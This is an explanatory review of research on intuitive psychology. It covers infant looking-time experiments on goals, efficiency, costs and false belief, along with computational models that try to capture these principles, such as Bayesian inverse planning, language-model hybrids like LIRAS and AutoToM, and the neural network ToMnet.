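# Whether learned models of other agents capture the principles of human intuitive psychology

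## What people assume about other agents, and what it would mean for a machine to share it

Intuitive psychology is the set of everyday assumptions people use to explain and predict behaviour from goals, preferences, costs and beliefs. Someone who sees a neighbour walk towards a bus stop, pat his pockets and turn back will guess that he wants to catch a bus, has noticed that his wallet is missing and believes it is at home. The observer can't see any of these things, but infers them by assuming that people want things, avoid needless effort and act on what they believe. In a review of research on infants, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe two such expectations, that agents act efficiently and that they act consistently with their mental states. In this literature, an agent is anything that pursues goals, whether a person or a cartoon circle.

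Computer scientists build observer models that do a similar job. From observations or a written description of an agent, these models predict its actions, goals or beliefs. A model trained on thousands of examples can predict well, but its score alone doesn't show whether it has learned the general assumptions that people make or relies on cues that happen to work on the test. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a paper that turns infant experiments into tests for machines, says it is unclear whether machines "learn or hold the core psychology principles that drive human reasoning".

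### How researchers find out what an infant expects

Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers time how long they look. This method, called violation of expectation, infers what an observer expected from how surprised the observer is by an outcome. The infant first watches an agent behave in its usual way, a phase called familiarization. Some experimenters run a fixed number of these trials, and others continue until the infant's looking time drops (habituation). The infant then sees two new events, one that fits the expectation under study and one that breaks it. If infants look longer at the event that breaks it, researchers take this as a sign that they held the expectation.

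Infants also look longer at anything that looks new, even if it doesn't violate their expectations. A careful experimenter therefore makes the surprising event look like what the infant has already seen, or at least look no newer than the expected one.

Critics have long suspected that the method picks up noise, or reactions to colour and movement. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked on average 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at an expected but new-looking event than at the last event of the opening phase. Both effects are modest (0.29 and 0.24 on a standardized scale), but they vary with different factors. The response to unexpected events was smaller in older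 infants, while the response to visual novelty was larger in studies that used habituation. This pattern would be hard to explain if infants reacted only to how things look. The estimate for unexpected events may be somewhat too high, since one of two checks for publication bias suggested that small studies with weak results were missing.

Researchers still dispute what happens in the infant's head during those extra two seconds. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 49 adults as they watched films modelled on infant studies. Early visual areas responded similarly to expected and unexpected events, whereas areas involved in goal-directed attention responded more to the unexpected ones. This is evidence against a purely visual explanation, at least in adults, but researchers disagree about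 how closely infant brains resemble adult ones.

### Four findings from infants

A person who reaches for a toy could be aiming at the toy or at the spot where it sits. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a test that Amanda Woodward devised in 1998 to distinguish these interpretations. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for and grasp the same one of two objects on a table until they lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the objects' places, and the hand reached either for the old object in its new place or for the other object in the old place. Infants looked longer when the hand went for the other object, even though the arm was following its familiar path. They had taken the object, not the place, as the goal. Woodward did not find this pattern in nine-month-olds who watched an inanimate object about the size of an arm touch the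 toy.

An observer who knows an agent's goal can form expectations about the route it will take. György Gergely and colleagues tested this with 12-month-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). In their animation, a small circle repeatedly jumped over a block to reach a large circle. Then the block was removed, and the small circle either made the same jump over empty space or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it before and the straight path was new. A control group makes this result persuasive, as Gergely describes in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* Those infants had watched the same jumps while the block stood behind the small circle, out of its path, so they had never seen the circle behave efficiently. At test they looked equally long at both events. If infants simply liked watching jumps, both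 groups would have looked longer at the jump.

The efficiency assumption also lets an observer infer the reason for a strange action. In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003), Csibra and colleagues showed infants a circle that jumped on its way to its goal while a screen hid the area beneath the jump. The screen then lifted to reveal either an obstacle or nothing. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when there was nothing there, which suggests that they had inferred an obstacle from the jump. Nine-month-olds did not. In a companion experiment, a large ball followed a small one out of view, and the infants had to infer that it was chasing the small one. Again the 12-month-olds succeeded and the nine-month-olds failed. Gergely treats both results as the same kind of inference, in which an infant who can see any two of the action, the goal and the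 physical constraints infers the third.

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments, with 80 infants in total, on whether infants infer an agent's preferences from the effort it makes to reach a goal. In the first, an agent jumped a low barrier to reach a square but refused to jump a medium one. The same agent jumped the medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused a high one. At test, the agent stood on flat ground midway between the two shapes. Infants looked for about 28 seconds when it went to the square and 22 seconds when it went to the triangle, so they seem to have expected it to choose the triangle.

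The reasoning that Liu and colleagues attribute to the infants rests on utility, the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of the actions needed to reach it:

U = R − C

In the simplest version, an agent acts when U is positive and stays put when it is negative. If the agent jumps the medium barrier for the triangle but not for the square, the triangle's reward must be greater than the cost of that jump and the square's reward must be smaller, so the triangle is worth more to the agent. An observer could not learn this by counting visits, because the agent reached both targets equally often.

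High jumps are also longer and faster, and the infants might have been tracking one of those features. The researchers replaced the barriers with ramps, to control for distance and speed, and then with gaps of different widths, where the harder jump went no higher. The result held both times. They concluded that infants represent cost abstractly, as something like effort. All three experiments involve physical exertion, so they do not show whether infants treat risk or mental effort the same way. Nor do they show where the ability comes from. Ten-month-olds cannot jump barriers, but they could have learned about effort by watching other people or lifting their own arms. Woo et al. (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, argue that infants can interpret reaching without having reached for anything themselves. This weakens the idea that they must learn it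 from their own actions, though they may still learn it by watching.

### Why false belief comes later

An observer could make sense of the agent's actions in all four of these experiments without considering what is in the agent's mind, because the toy, the block and the gap are all visible, or would be if the screen were lifted. Gergely argues that one-year-olds may do this. In what he calls the teleological stance, the infant explains an action by the future state it brings about and the obstacles around it, without attributing any desire or belief to the agent.

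That approach fails when someone is mistaken. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, including false beliefs, to others. The standard test is a false-belief task, in which the right answer depends on what a character believes rather than on the facts. The best known is the Sally-Anne task of 1985. In the version told by Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers from the facts will point to the couch. To say "on the table", the child has to keep track of where Sally thinks the sandwich is, separately from where it actually is.

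Children pass spoken false-belief tasks at around age four, according to *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*. This is the main reason for placing false belief after the other abilities. Shu and colleagues regard goals, efficiency and costs as the building blocks for understanding false belief.

Some researchers think children understand false belief long before age four. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a well-known experiment in which 15-month-olds watched an actor search for a toy that had moved while she was away. They looked longer when she searched its new location than when she searched where she had left it. But part of the evidence for early understanding has held up poorly. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra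 (2007)*, repeated an influential eye-tracking study with 160 two-year-olds, with two of the original authors on the team. They found no sign that the children anticipated the agent's action at all, so the procedure could hardly show what the children thought the agent believed. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), by a large collaboration between laboratories, tested whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows a fact and when she is ignorant of it, which is simpler than false belief. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted, though the task may have been too hard for them for other reasons. It is therefore not well established that infants understand false belief, although it is well established that children succeed on spoken tasks at four.

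### Principles and shortcuts

A principle here is an abstract assumption about how agents act, such as "agents reach goals efficiently", that applies in new situations. A shortcut is a surface regularity that gives right answers on a test without representing the mental states the test is about. A badly chosen test can't show whether a model has learned a principle or a shortcut.

Gergely's own experiments had this problem because the efficient route was also the shortest in every animation. The psychologist Paul Harris pointed out to him that infants might expect agents to take the shortest path, which requires no notion of effort. So Gergely's group built a display in which the shortest path took more effort than a longer one. A rectangle had to get past a wall to reach a circle. During habituation, the wall had a single gap on the straight line between them, sometimes wide and sometimes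 so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through with visible effort. At test, the wall had two gaps, the narrow one on the straight line and a wide one further down. If infants expect agents to minimize effort rather than distance, they should expect the rectangle to take the detour through the wide gap instead of squeezing through the narrow one.

Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the squeeze, which means they expected the detour. A control group that had previously seen the rectangle squeeze through the gap when it could have gone round the wall showed the opposite pattern. Gergely suggests that these infants may have concluded that this particular rectangle tended to squeeze through gaps.

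The experiment rules out one shortcut, but Liu and Spelke (2017) raise another possibility, that infants might begin with only the assumption that goal-directed agents move across flat surfaces while facing their goals, and acquire the principle later. Researchers have to build the case for a principle gradually, by showing that one simple rule after another fails to predict what infants do.

Belief tasks have shortcuts too. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A machine could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just from the fact that forks are usually there, without considering what Anne believes.

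### A theory that can be wrong about people

Intuitive psychology belongs to the observer. It is a theory about how agents behave, and real agents often behave otherwise.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely people's choices between gambles follow the textbook rule of maximizing expected value. The rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results and take the option with the larger total. Offered four dollars for certain or an even chance of ten dollars, someone who follows the rule takes the gamble, which is worth five dollars on average. Across 9,831 problems, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with this rule, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Yet psychologists have found that people interpret someone else's choices as if the chooser were rational.

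The same researchers then tested language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule but only 0.61 with the choices people had made. In a separate task, it inferred what people liked from what they picked, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers. So a machine can closely match human intuitive psychology when interpreting people's choices and still be poor at predicting them.

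### Three standards for a machine

The least demanding standard is behaviour-matching, which requires only that the machine give the answers people give. Hu and colleagues illustrate its weakness with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognizes its reflection by touching its own forehead rather than the mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass the test, but nobody would conclude that it recognizes itself, or that the test is worthless for children.

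A stricter standard requires the machine to give the same answers as people in situations unlike those it trained on. Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A machine that only stores products in a table can't multiply a pair of numbers it hasn't seen before. An equivalent test for intuitive psychology is to train a machine on agents that cross a pit by a bridge instead of walking round it, then test whether it applies the same efficiency principle to agents that go through a hole in a barrier. AGENT mainly evaluates this kind of transfer, whereas the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, another set of machine tests inspired by infant research, concentrates on whether a model can learn the concepts at all from one large training set.

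Computation-matching is stricter still, since it requires the machine to reach its answers by the same kind of computation as people. A program that multiplies by repeated addition, working out 47 times 23 by adding up forty-seven 23s, will be right for any pair of whole numbers, but it does not use the column multiplication that children learn at school. Hu and colleagues favour this standard for theory of mind. They argue that nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, so researchers would do better to specify the underlying computation and design tests around it.

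Psychologists do not agree on what computation people use to understand other agents. Many think that people have a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and run it in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Others think that people imagine what they themselves would do in the agent's place, and still others that people read mental states fairly directly from visible features of movement. Every test measures behaviour, so evidence about computation is mostly indirect. It comes from the pattern of successes and failures across many situations or, in a machine, from examining the parts that produce the answer.

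Researchers disagree about what a machine needs in order to do more than match behaviour. Some hold that its designers must build in a model of how agents plan. Others think a network can learn the principles if it observes enough behaviour. Sceptics reply that the apparent successes of learned models come from shortcuts, and that the models fail when a test removes the cue they relied on.

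## The view that a model of planning must be built in

Researchers who want to build a model of planning into machines start from the claim that people understand others by running such a model in reverse. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call this inverse planning. An observer infers an agent's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would lead a planner to take the observed actions. They compare this to vision. A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Planning likewise turns a goal into actions, and the observer recovers the goal from the actions.

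The main argument for giving a machine a planner, instead of letting it learn from examples, is that a planner can handle new situations. A program could estimate from recordings how often people with each goal take each action, but it might need new recordings whenever someone moved a wall. A planner needs only the new floor plan to work out what an efficient agent would do, so it can interpret the actions of the first person to walk through a room. Shu and colleagues built a planner into BIPaCK, their model for the AGENT tests, and Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built one into HBToM, a hierarchical Bayesian model for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

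### Running a planner backwards

Baker and colleagues worked the idea out for small mazes seen from above, 17 squares wide and nine high, in which a dot moves towards one of three marked goals. The program starts with the positions of the walls, the moves they allow and the cost of each move. A step along a row or column costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2, its length. Standing still also costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The costs stop when it reaches its goal.

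The observer needs a prior, which is the probability P(g) of each goal g before the agent moves. If there are three goals and no reason to favour any of them, each has a prior probability of 1/3.

The planner then finds the lowest-cost route to each goal from every square in the maze. It assigns every possible move a value, Q(s, a, g), which is minus the total cost of making move a from square s and then taking the best route to goal g. A move away from the goal has a lower value than a move towards it because the agent will have to walk back.

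Agents don't always make the best move, so the model adds some noise to their choices:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

The sum runs over all the moves a′ open to the agent. This rule is called softmax, and β is its efficiency parameter. When β = 0 the agent moves at random, and when β is large it almost always makes the best move. In the first maze experiment, β = 2 fit people's judgements best. The best move is then about seven times as likely as a move that wastes one step (e² ≈ 7.4).

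Bayes' rule turns the planner round. The probability of a whole path, given a goal, is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and

P(g | path) ∝ P(path | g) × P(g)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total over all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable when the path is the one an efficient agent with that goal would take, and less probable when a more efficient path to that goal was available. To predict the next move, the observer averages the move probabilities over the goals, weighting each goal by its posterior (its probability after the evidence).

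The formulas don't specify what kinds of goal an observer considers, and this turned out to matter a great deal. If a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs the other way, she may be heading erratically for one fixed goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. Baker and colleagues wrote a version of the model for each explanation and compared all three with a rule of thumb based only on the agent's latest move.

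Sixteen adults watched the dot and rated the goals at various points along its path. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with the predictions of the model in which goals can change, and at 0.96 with those of the rule of thumb. Inverse planning and the rule of thumb gave much the same answers except on a few trials in which the wall had a gap and the agent walked round the wall anyway. At one point its last few steps fitted goals A and B equally well, yet people rated A nearly twice as likely, as they should if they reasoned that an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The planning models reproduced this judgement, while the rule of thumb made A and B about equally likely.

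In a second experiment, people saw the whole path and judged which goal the agent had had in mind at an earlier point. The changeable-goal model reached 0.95 and the rule of thumb 0.91, but the two planning models with a fixed final goal reached only 0.57 and 0.58. Planning models with the wrong assumptions about goals did much worse than the rule of thumb, so planning alone can't explain the good fits.

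### What a choice reveals depends on what it cost

The mazes involve costs but no differences in how much the agent wants each goal. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, add these differences. They propose that people, from early infancy, assume that others choose the plan with the highest utility, and that they use this assumption to infer costs and rewards from behaviour. The formula has the same shape as before, with C for the costs and R for the rewards:

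P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R)

In one of their illustrations, a woman chooses between an orange and an apple. Some made-up numbers show how the inference works. Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either she prefers oranges, with a reward of 10 for the orange and 4 for the apple, or she likes both equally, with a reward of 5 for each. She chooses by softmax with β = 1, and she picks the orange.

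Put the orange on a high shelf, so that it costs 6 to get, while the apple costs 2. If she prefers oranges, the orange has a utility of 10 − 6 = 4 and the apple 4 − 2 = 2, so she picks the orange with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) ≈ 0.88. If she likes both the same, the utilities are −1 and 3, and the probability is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e³) ≈ 0.018. The posterior probability that she prefers oranges is therefore

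0.88 / (0.88 + 0.018) ≈ 0.98

With the effort levels swapped, getting the orange takes 2 units of effort and getting the apple takes 6. If she prefers oranges, she is almost certain to pick the orange. If she likes both the same, she will still pick it with probability 0.98, because it is easier to get. The posterior probability that she prefers oranges is 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.98) ≈ 0.50, so the observer learns almost nothing from her choice.

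A program that counted past choices would record one orange and no apples in both cases. The inverse planner would predict her next choice differently. If both fruits were equally easy to reach, it would give the orange a probability of 0.99 after the climb and 0.75 after the easy pick. Its confidence also depends on β. At β = 0.1, it assumes her choices are so erratic that even the climb is weak evidence of her preference, and the posterior falls from 0.98 to 0.58.

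The same reasoning applies in reverse to refusals. Someone who turns down something easy to get probably doesn't want it much. If it is hard to get, she may want it but not think it worth the effort.

Young children seem to make such allowances. In experiments that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had picked each treat once, yet the children said it preferred crackers. In another experiment, the cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and two puppets both took cookies. The children knew that one puppet liked crackers better and the other liked both equally. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that liked crackers better, although neither had tried to climb. Two-year-olds make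 similar allowances when they judge character. They watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another succeed only after several tries. When both then refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the clumsier puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

Each of these tasks offers two answers, and a child could choose the right one by roughly allowing for distance or difficulty. Graded judgements by adults test the formula more stringently. A separate paper with the same main title, *The naïve utility calculus*, compared adults' judgements about agents crossing complex landscapes with the predictions of two models. The model that inferred costs and rewards together fitted the judgements better than the model that used simple goal inference.

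### Adding beliefs: the food-truck studies

A model of planning that assumes the agent always knows where everything is can't explain an agent who is mistaken. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to include beliefs. In its example, three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots on a campus, so at least one is always missing. A student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

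The adults who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had believed that the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. That truck appears nowhere in the scene, so an observer who looked only for the object at the end of an efficient path would never have considered it.

To reproduce this inference, the model gives the agent a belief, in the form of a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and then plans. It expects a certain reward from each truck and pays a small cost for each step. For a single action A, the observer computes

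P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, D the agent's desires, V what it sees, and B₀ and B₁ its beliefs before and after looking. Read from the right, the formula starts with the observer's prior over situations, desires and initial beliefs. The observer then works out what the agent would see, how that would change its beliefs, and how likely it would then be to act as it did. In the lunch story, a student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. A student who was sure the far spot was empty would not have gone to look. The best remaining explanation is that the student wanted Mexican food and thought he had a fair chance of finding it.

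The first experiment used 78 short animations, which varied the trucks, the building, the starting point and the path. Sixteen adults rated how much the agent liked each truck and what the agent had believed at the start. In the second experiment, 176 adults watched an agent search for food carts that were hidden from the participants. They knew which food the agent preferred and that some carts might be closed, and had to infer each cart's location from the agent's path.

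Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives. One assumed that the agent knows where every truck is, and another assumed that walking takes no effort. The third did not represent mental states and predicted ratings directly from features of the agent's motion. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
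|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model predicted people's ratings of beliefs as well as the full model did, without representing beliefs. But it needed ten weights fitted to the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, and it still did poorly on the hidden carts. The full model kept the same structure in both experiments, although the researchers had not developed it for the hidden-cart task. This contrast is the study's best evidence that people use something more general than a set of cues.

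The study has limits, though. The researchers excluded five of the 78 animations because the agent's behaviour made no sense for a rational planner, so the fit covers only behaviour that the theory can explain. The ratings of desires depended almost entirely on which of seven broad types of story people saw, and within a type the model's finer predictions explained almost none of the remaining variation (a partial correlation of 0.07). All the participants were adults, and Baker and colleagues say that the ability may develop through experience and need not be hard-wired. If adults invert a model of planning, that is a reason to think a machine with human-like understanding should do so too, but it doesn't show that engineers must build the model in.

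Later studies have extended inverse planning well beyond trucks and mazes. People can infer the mental state of someone they never saw, for example guessing from a chewed pencil that its owner was anxious. The model in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* reconstructs the actions that could have left such traces, and it matched people's judgements better than a simple cue-based model. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants watched an agent start to rearrange some blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it intended. In other trials, they saw the initial and final arrangements and judged how the agent had begun. A planning model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.88, higher than those of a heuristic model.

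### Do people plan rationally enough?

One objection is that real people plan poorly. As the previous section described, their choices between gambles follow the expected-value rule only loosely. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that they are describing what people assume about others. Intuitive physics also oversimplifies the world, but it works well enough for everyday life. Baker and colleagues add that people may well plan efficiently when they walk towards food, which is a much older problem than choosing between gambles. They also suggest that economists' demonstrations of irrational choice surprise people because people expect each other to be rational.

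This is a good defence of the theory as an account of human observers, but it helps less if the aim is to build a machine that predicts what people will do. The softmax rule makes serious mistakes rare and spreads the rest evenly, whereas someone who plans only a few steps ahead will make particular, predictable mistakes. To address this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in 2020 replaced the ideal planner with one that plans part of the way, acts, and then plans again. An observer with this model can recognize a goal even when the agent pursues it badly.

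Inverse planning also takes a lot of computation. In the hidden-cart task, the program had to make a plan for each of 24 possible worlds and for each belief the agent might have started with, and finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general. Baker and colleagues point out that approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. They don't claim that people consider every combination of beliefs and desires at once. An observer might guess the desires first, use them to work out the beliefs, and then revise the desires. Their theory describes what people compute but not the steps they use to compute it. This makes the theory easier to defend, but it also means that a close fit to people's answers does not meet the computation-matching standard.

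The most practical objection is that a researcher has to specify the agent's world by hand. For each of these experiments, that meant writing down the map, the possible goals, the costs and what the agent could see. Nobody could do that in advance for every kitchen or office a household robot might enter. Since 2025, several groups have tried using language models to write these specifications.

### Letting a language model write the planning model

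In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) keep a built-in planner but use a language model to set up the problem it solves. Their system, LIRAS, receives the pictures and written instructions that human participants saw, plus a list of possible actions and the size of the grid. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small language model that can also read images, translates the instructions into a formal planning language, lists the goals, beliefs and costs the agent might have, and reads each picture square by square. The planner and inference engine are ordinary software. The planner estimates the utility of each action, and the inference engine, based on a 2020 method by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, computes the probabilities.

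On the food-truck animations, LIRAS's answers had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings of beliefs and 0.75 with their ratings of desires. The correlations for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone were 0.01 and 0.23. Ying and colleagues also tested a version in which the language model wrote the whole planning model but answered the questions itself instead of using the inference engine. Its correlations were 0.03 and 0.19, so writing the planning model did not help this language model without the inference engine.

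LIRAS had a less consistent advantage over a stronger language model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 0.52 and 0.45 on the food trucks. In a task about an astronaut crossing alien terrain, o3 was far behind LIRAS in judging how much the astronaut valued the packages along the way (0.33 against 0.87), but slightly ahead in judging how hard each terrain was to cross (0.80 against 0.75). The remaining tests used mazes in which a player needs keys to unlock doors and reach a gem. There, o3 roughly matched LIRAS in four of five versions but fell behind (0.52 against 0.75) when the instructions said that one key could open several doors. In one such maze, this rule meant that the key the player was heading for put a second gem within reach. People and LIRAS accounted for this and rated the two gems about equally likely, while the language models that worked alone still favored one gem. Models have improved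 a great deal since o3, so these gaps from 2025 may no longer hold.

LIRAS also works only on grids and cannot handle competition between agents well. Someone has to specify the rules, even basic ones such as that people can't walk through buildings.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, go further and let the program decide which mental states to model. Given a question about a story, the program proposes a small model and has a language model suggest a few possible values for each hidden variable. The language model also estimates how likely each value makes the others, and the program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. If the answer remains uncertain, the program adds another variable, such as a belief, or takes in an earlier moment of the story. It keeps an addition only if that raises the score

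U(M) = −H − α|M|

where H is the entropy of the answer (how widely the probability is spread over the options), |M| is the number of mental variables and α is the price of each one. Zhang and colleagues report the best results of the time on several benchmarks. The score does reward confidence and not accuracy, so a model that is sure of a wrong answer will look good. The program also depends on a sound description of events. When Ying and colleagues tried it on their mazes, the language models described the pictures so badly that it had little to work with.

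In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) adapted the food trucks into a text task about three restaurants. An agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one, finds the Japanese restaurant closed and returns to the Chinese one. GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes and estimated how likely each move would be under each hypothesis, and the program then applied Bayes' rule. The program assigned a probability of 48 per cent to the hypothesis that fits best, that the agent likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave that hypothesis 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent it would get if all 20 were equally likely.

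The researchers then repeated the task with seven language models and ten different paths, and compared the answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Doing the final calculation outside the language model helped some of the smaller models considerably. It made no difference for GPT-4o, the strongest model, which could combine the probabilities itself once the program had broken the problem into steps. This suggests that at least the arithmetic of inverse planning does not have to be built in.

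Gelpí and colleagues also tested their system on a benchmark about people looking for things in an apartment. Using GPT-4, it inferred the right goal 67.5 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74 per cent for people. When the person in the scene had a false belief, its accuracy was only 46.6 per cent. An earlier hybrid called BIP-ALM, which includes a symbolic planner, reached 68 per cent on the false-belief questions with a much weaker language model. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the planner helped.

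Work from 2026 divides along similar lines. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the theory to cases where the cost of an action depends on how two people are related. Its designers fixed the structure of the planning model and used a language model only to fill in the details of each situation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, and the robot has to infer which design the person has in mind. For each candidate design, a language model imagines what the person would plausibly do, and the robot compares this with what the person did, without computing the best plan for the design. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) likewise takes the probability of each action from a language model.

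In the original theory, the planner supplied the probability of an action given a mental state, which was calculated on the assumption that people act efficiently. Systems that get this probability from a language model still have Bayes' rule and a set of possible mental states built in. But any expectation that people will take the shorter route to what they want comes from the language model's training.

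## The view that the principles can be learned from observed behaviour

The food-truck studies used planners with a hand-written assumption that agents take efficient routes to what they want. A rival view is that a network trained to predict many different agents will learn such assumptions by itself. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) first stated this view in full in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They built ToMnet, a neural network that learns to model new agents from a few observations of their behaviour. They aimed to build a machine that predicts well, and left the comparison with human judgements to later work.

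### How ToMnet learns to predict strangers

ToMnet learns to predict the behaviour of agents that move around small mazes. For each agent, the network receives a few past episodes and a new maze, sometimes with the agent's opening moves, and predicts what the agent will do there. Its input doesn't include the agent's identity, goals or method of choosing actions. As it trains on many agents, the network gets better at predicting what a new one will do from little evidence, which researchers call meta-learning, or learning to learn.

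The network has three parts. The character net turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together:

e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode n)

This sum summarises whatever is stable about the agent, such as its favourite object. The mental state net takes e_char and the current episode so far and produces a second summary, e_mental, of the agent's state at that moment. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current layout of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible next move. In most of the experiments, it also outputs a probability for each object the agent might end up taking and each square it might visit.

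All three parts learn together. For the next move, training reduces the loss

−log P(a | x, e_char, e_mental)

where a is the move the agent made and x is the state of the maze. The loss is 0 if the network was certain of the right move, and 1.61 if it spread its bets evenly over the five possible moves. No part of ToMnet works out a route or subtracts costs from rewards. The designers' main hint about minds is the division between lasting character and passing mental state.

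### From random walkers to agents with habits

The simplest agents had no goals. Each moved up, down, left or right, or stayed put, with fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, with a parameter α that controls how lopsided they are. At α = 0.01 almost every agent repeats one move, while at α = 3 most agents mix all five. If an agent has made a certain move in n of N past observations, an ideal observer who knows α expects that move next with probability

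(n + α) / (N + 5α)

After a single observation, this comes to 1.01 / 1.05 ≈ 0.96 for the lopsided species and 4 / 16 = 0.25 for the mixed one. ToMnet's predictions came close to the ideal observer's, although nobody had given it the formula. Rabinowitz and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since neural networks can learn many kinds of statistical inference, and getting to know an agent begins as a problem of this kind.

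The next agents had goals and planned perfectly. Each maze held four coloured objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them and incurred a penalty of 0.01 for every step. After one complete past episode, ToMnet's predictions of the agent's next move and final object broadly matched what the agent did. In a harder version, the network was given only single moves from up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with each extra move. With no past moves, it still predicted that an agent would move out of corners and take the only object within reach. When the researchers limited e_char to two numbers and plotted them, agents with the same favourite object clustered together.

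They then raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for 20 per cent of the agents. No object was worth more than 1, so two steps could cancel the whole reward, and these agents generally took the closest object. ToMnet could distinguish the two kinds of agent from a single episode. If an agent had made a long trip to the orange object, the network predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the next maze. If it had taken a nearby green object, the network predicted that it would take a nearby object again. As in the example of the orange on the high shelf, only the choice that takes more effort reveals much about preference. But ToMnet was trained on both penalties, so the result doesn't show that it could handle a third.

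The last group were neural networks that had learned by trial and error to visit a subgoal and then collect a favourite object. One species was blind and sensed only its own last move and reward. Another saw the five-by-five block of squares around it but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 others. Without the character and mental state nets, its average loss on the next move was 1.12. Adding the character net alone reduced this to 0.86, the mental state net alone to 0.98, and both together to 0.73. With both nets, the probability ToMnet typically gave to the agent's actual move rose from about 0.33 to 0.48. Shuffling the summaries among agents raised the loss to 2.02, worse than giving every move equal probability, so the predictions depended on the summaries.

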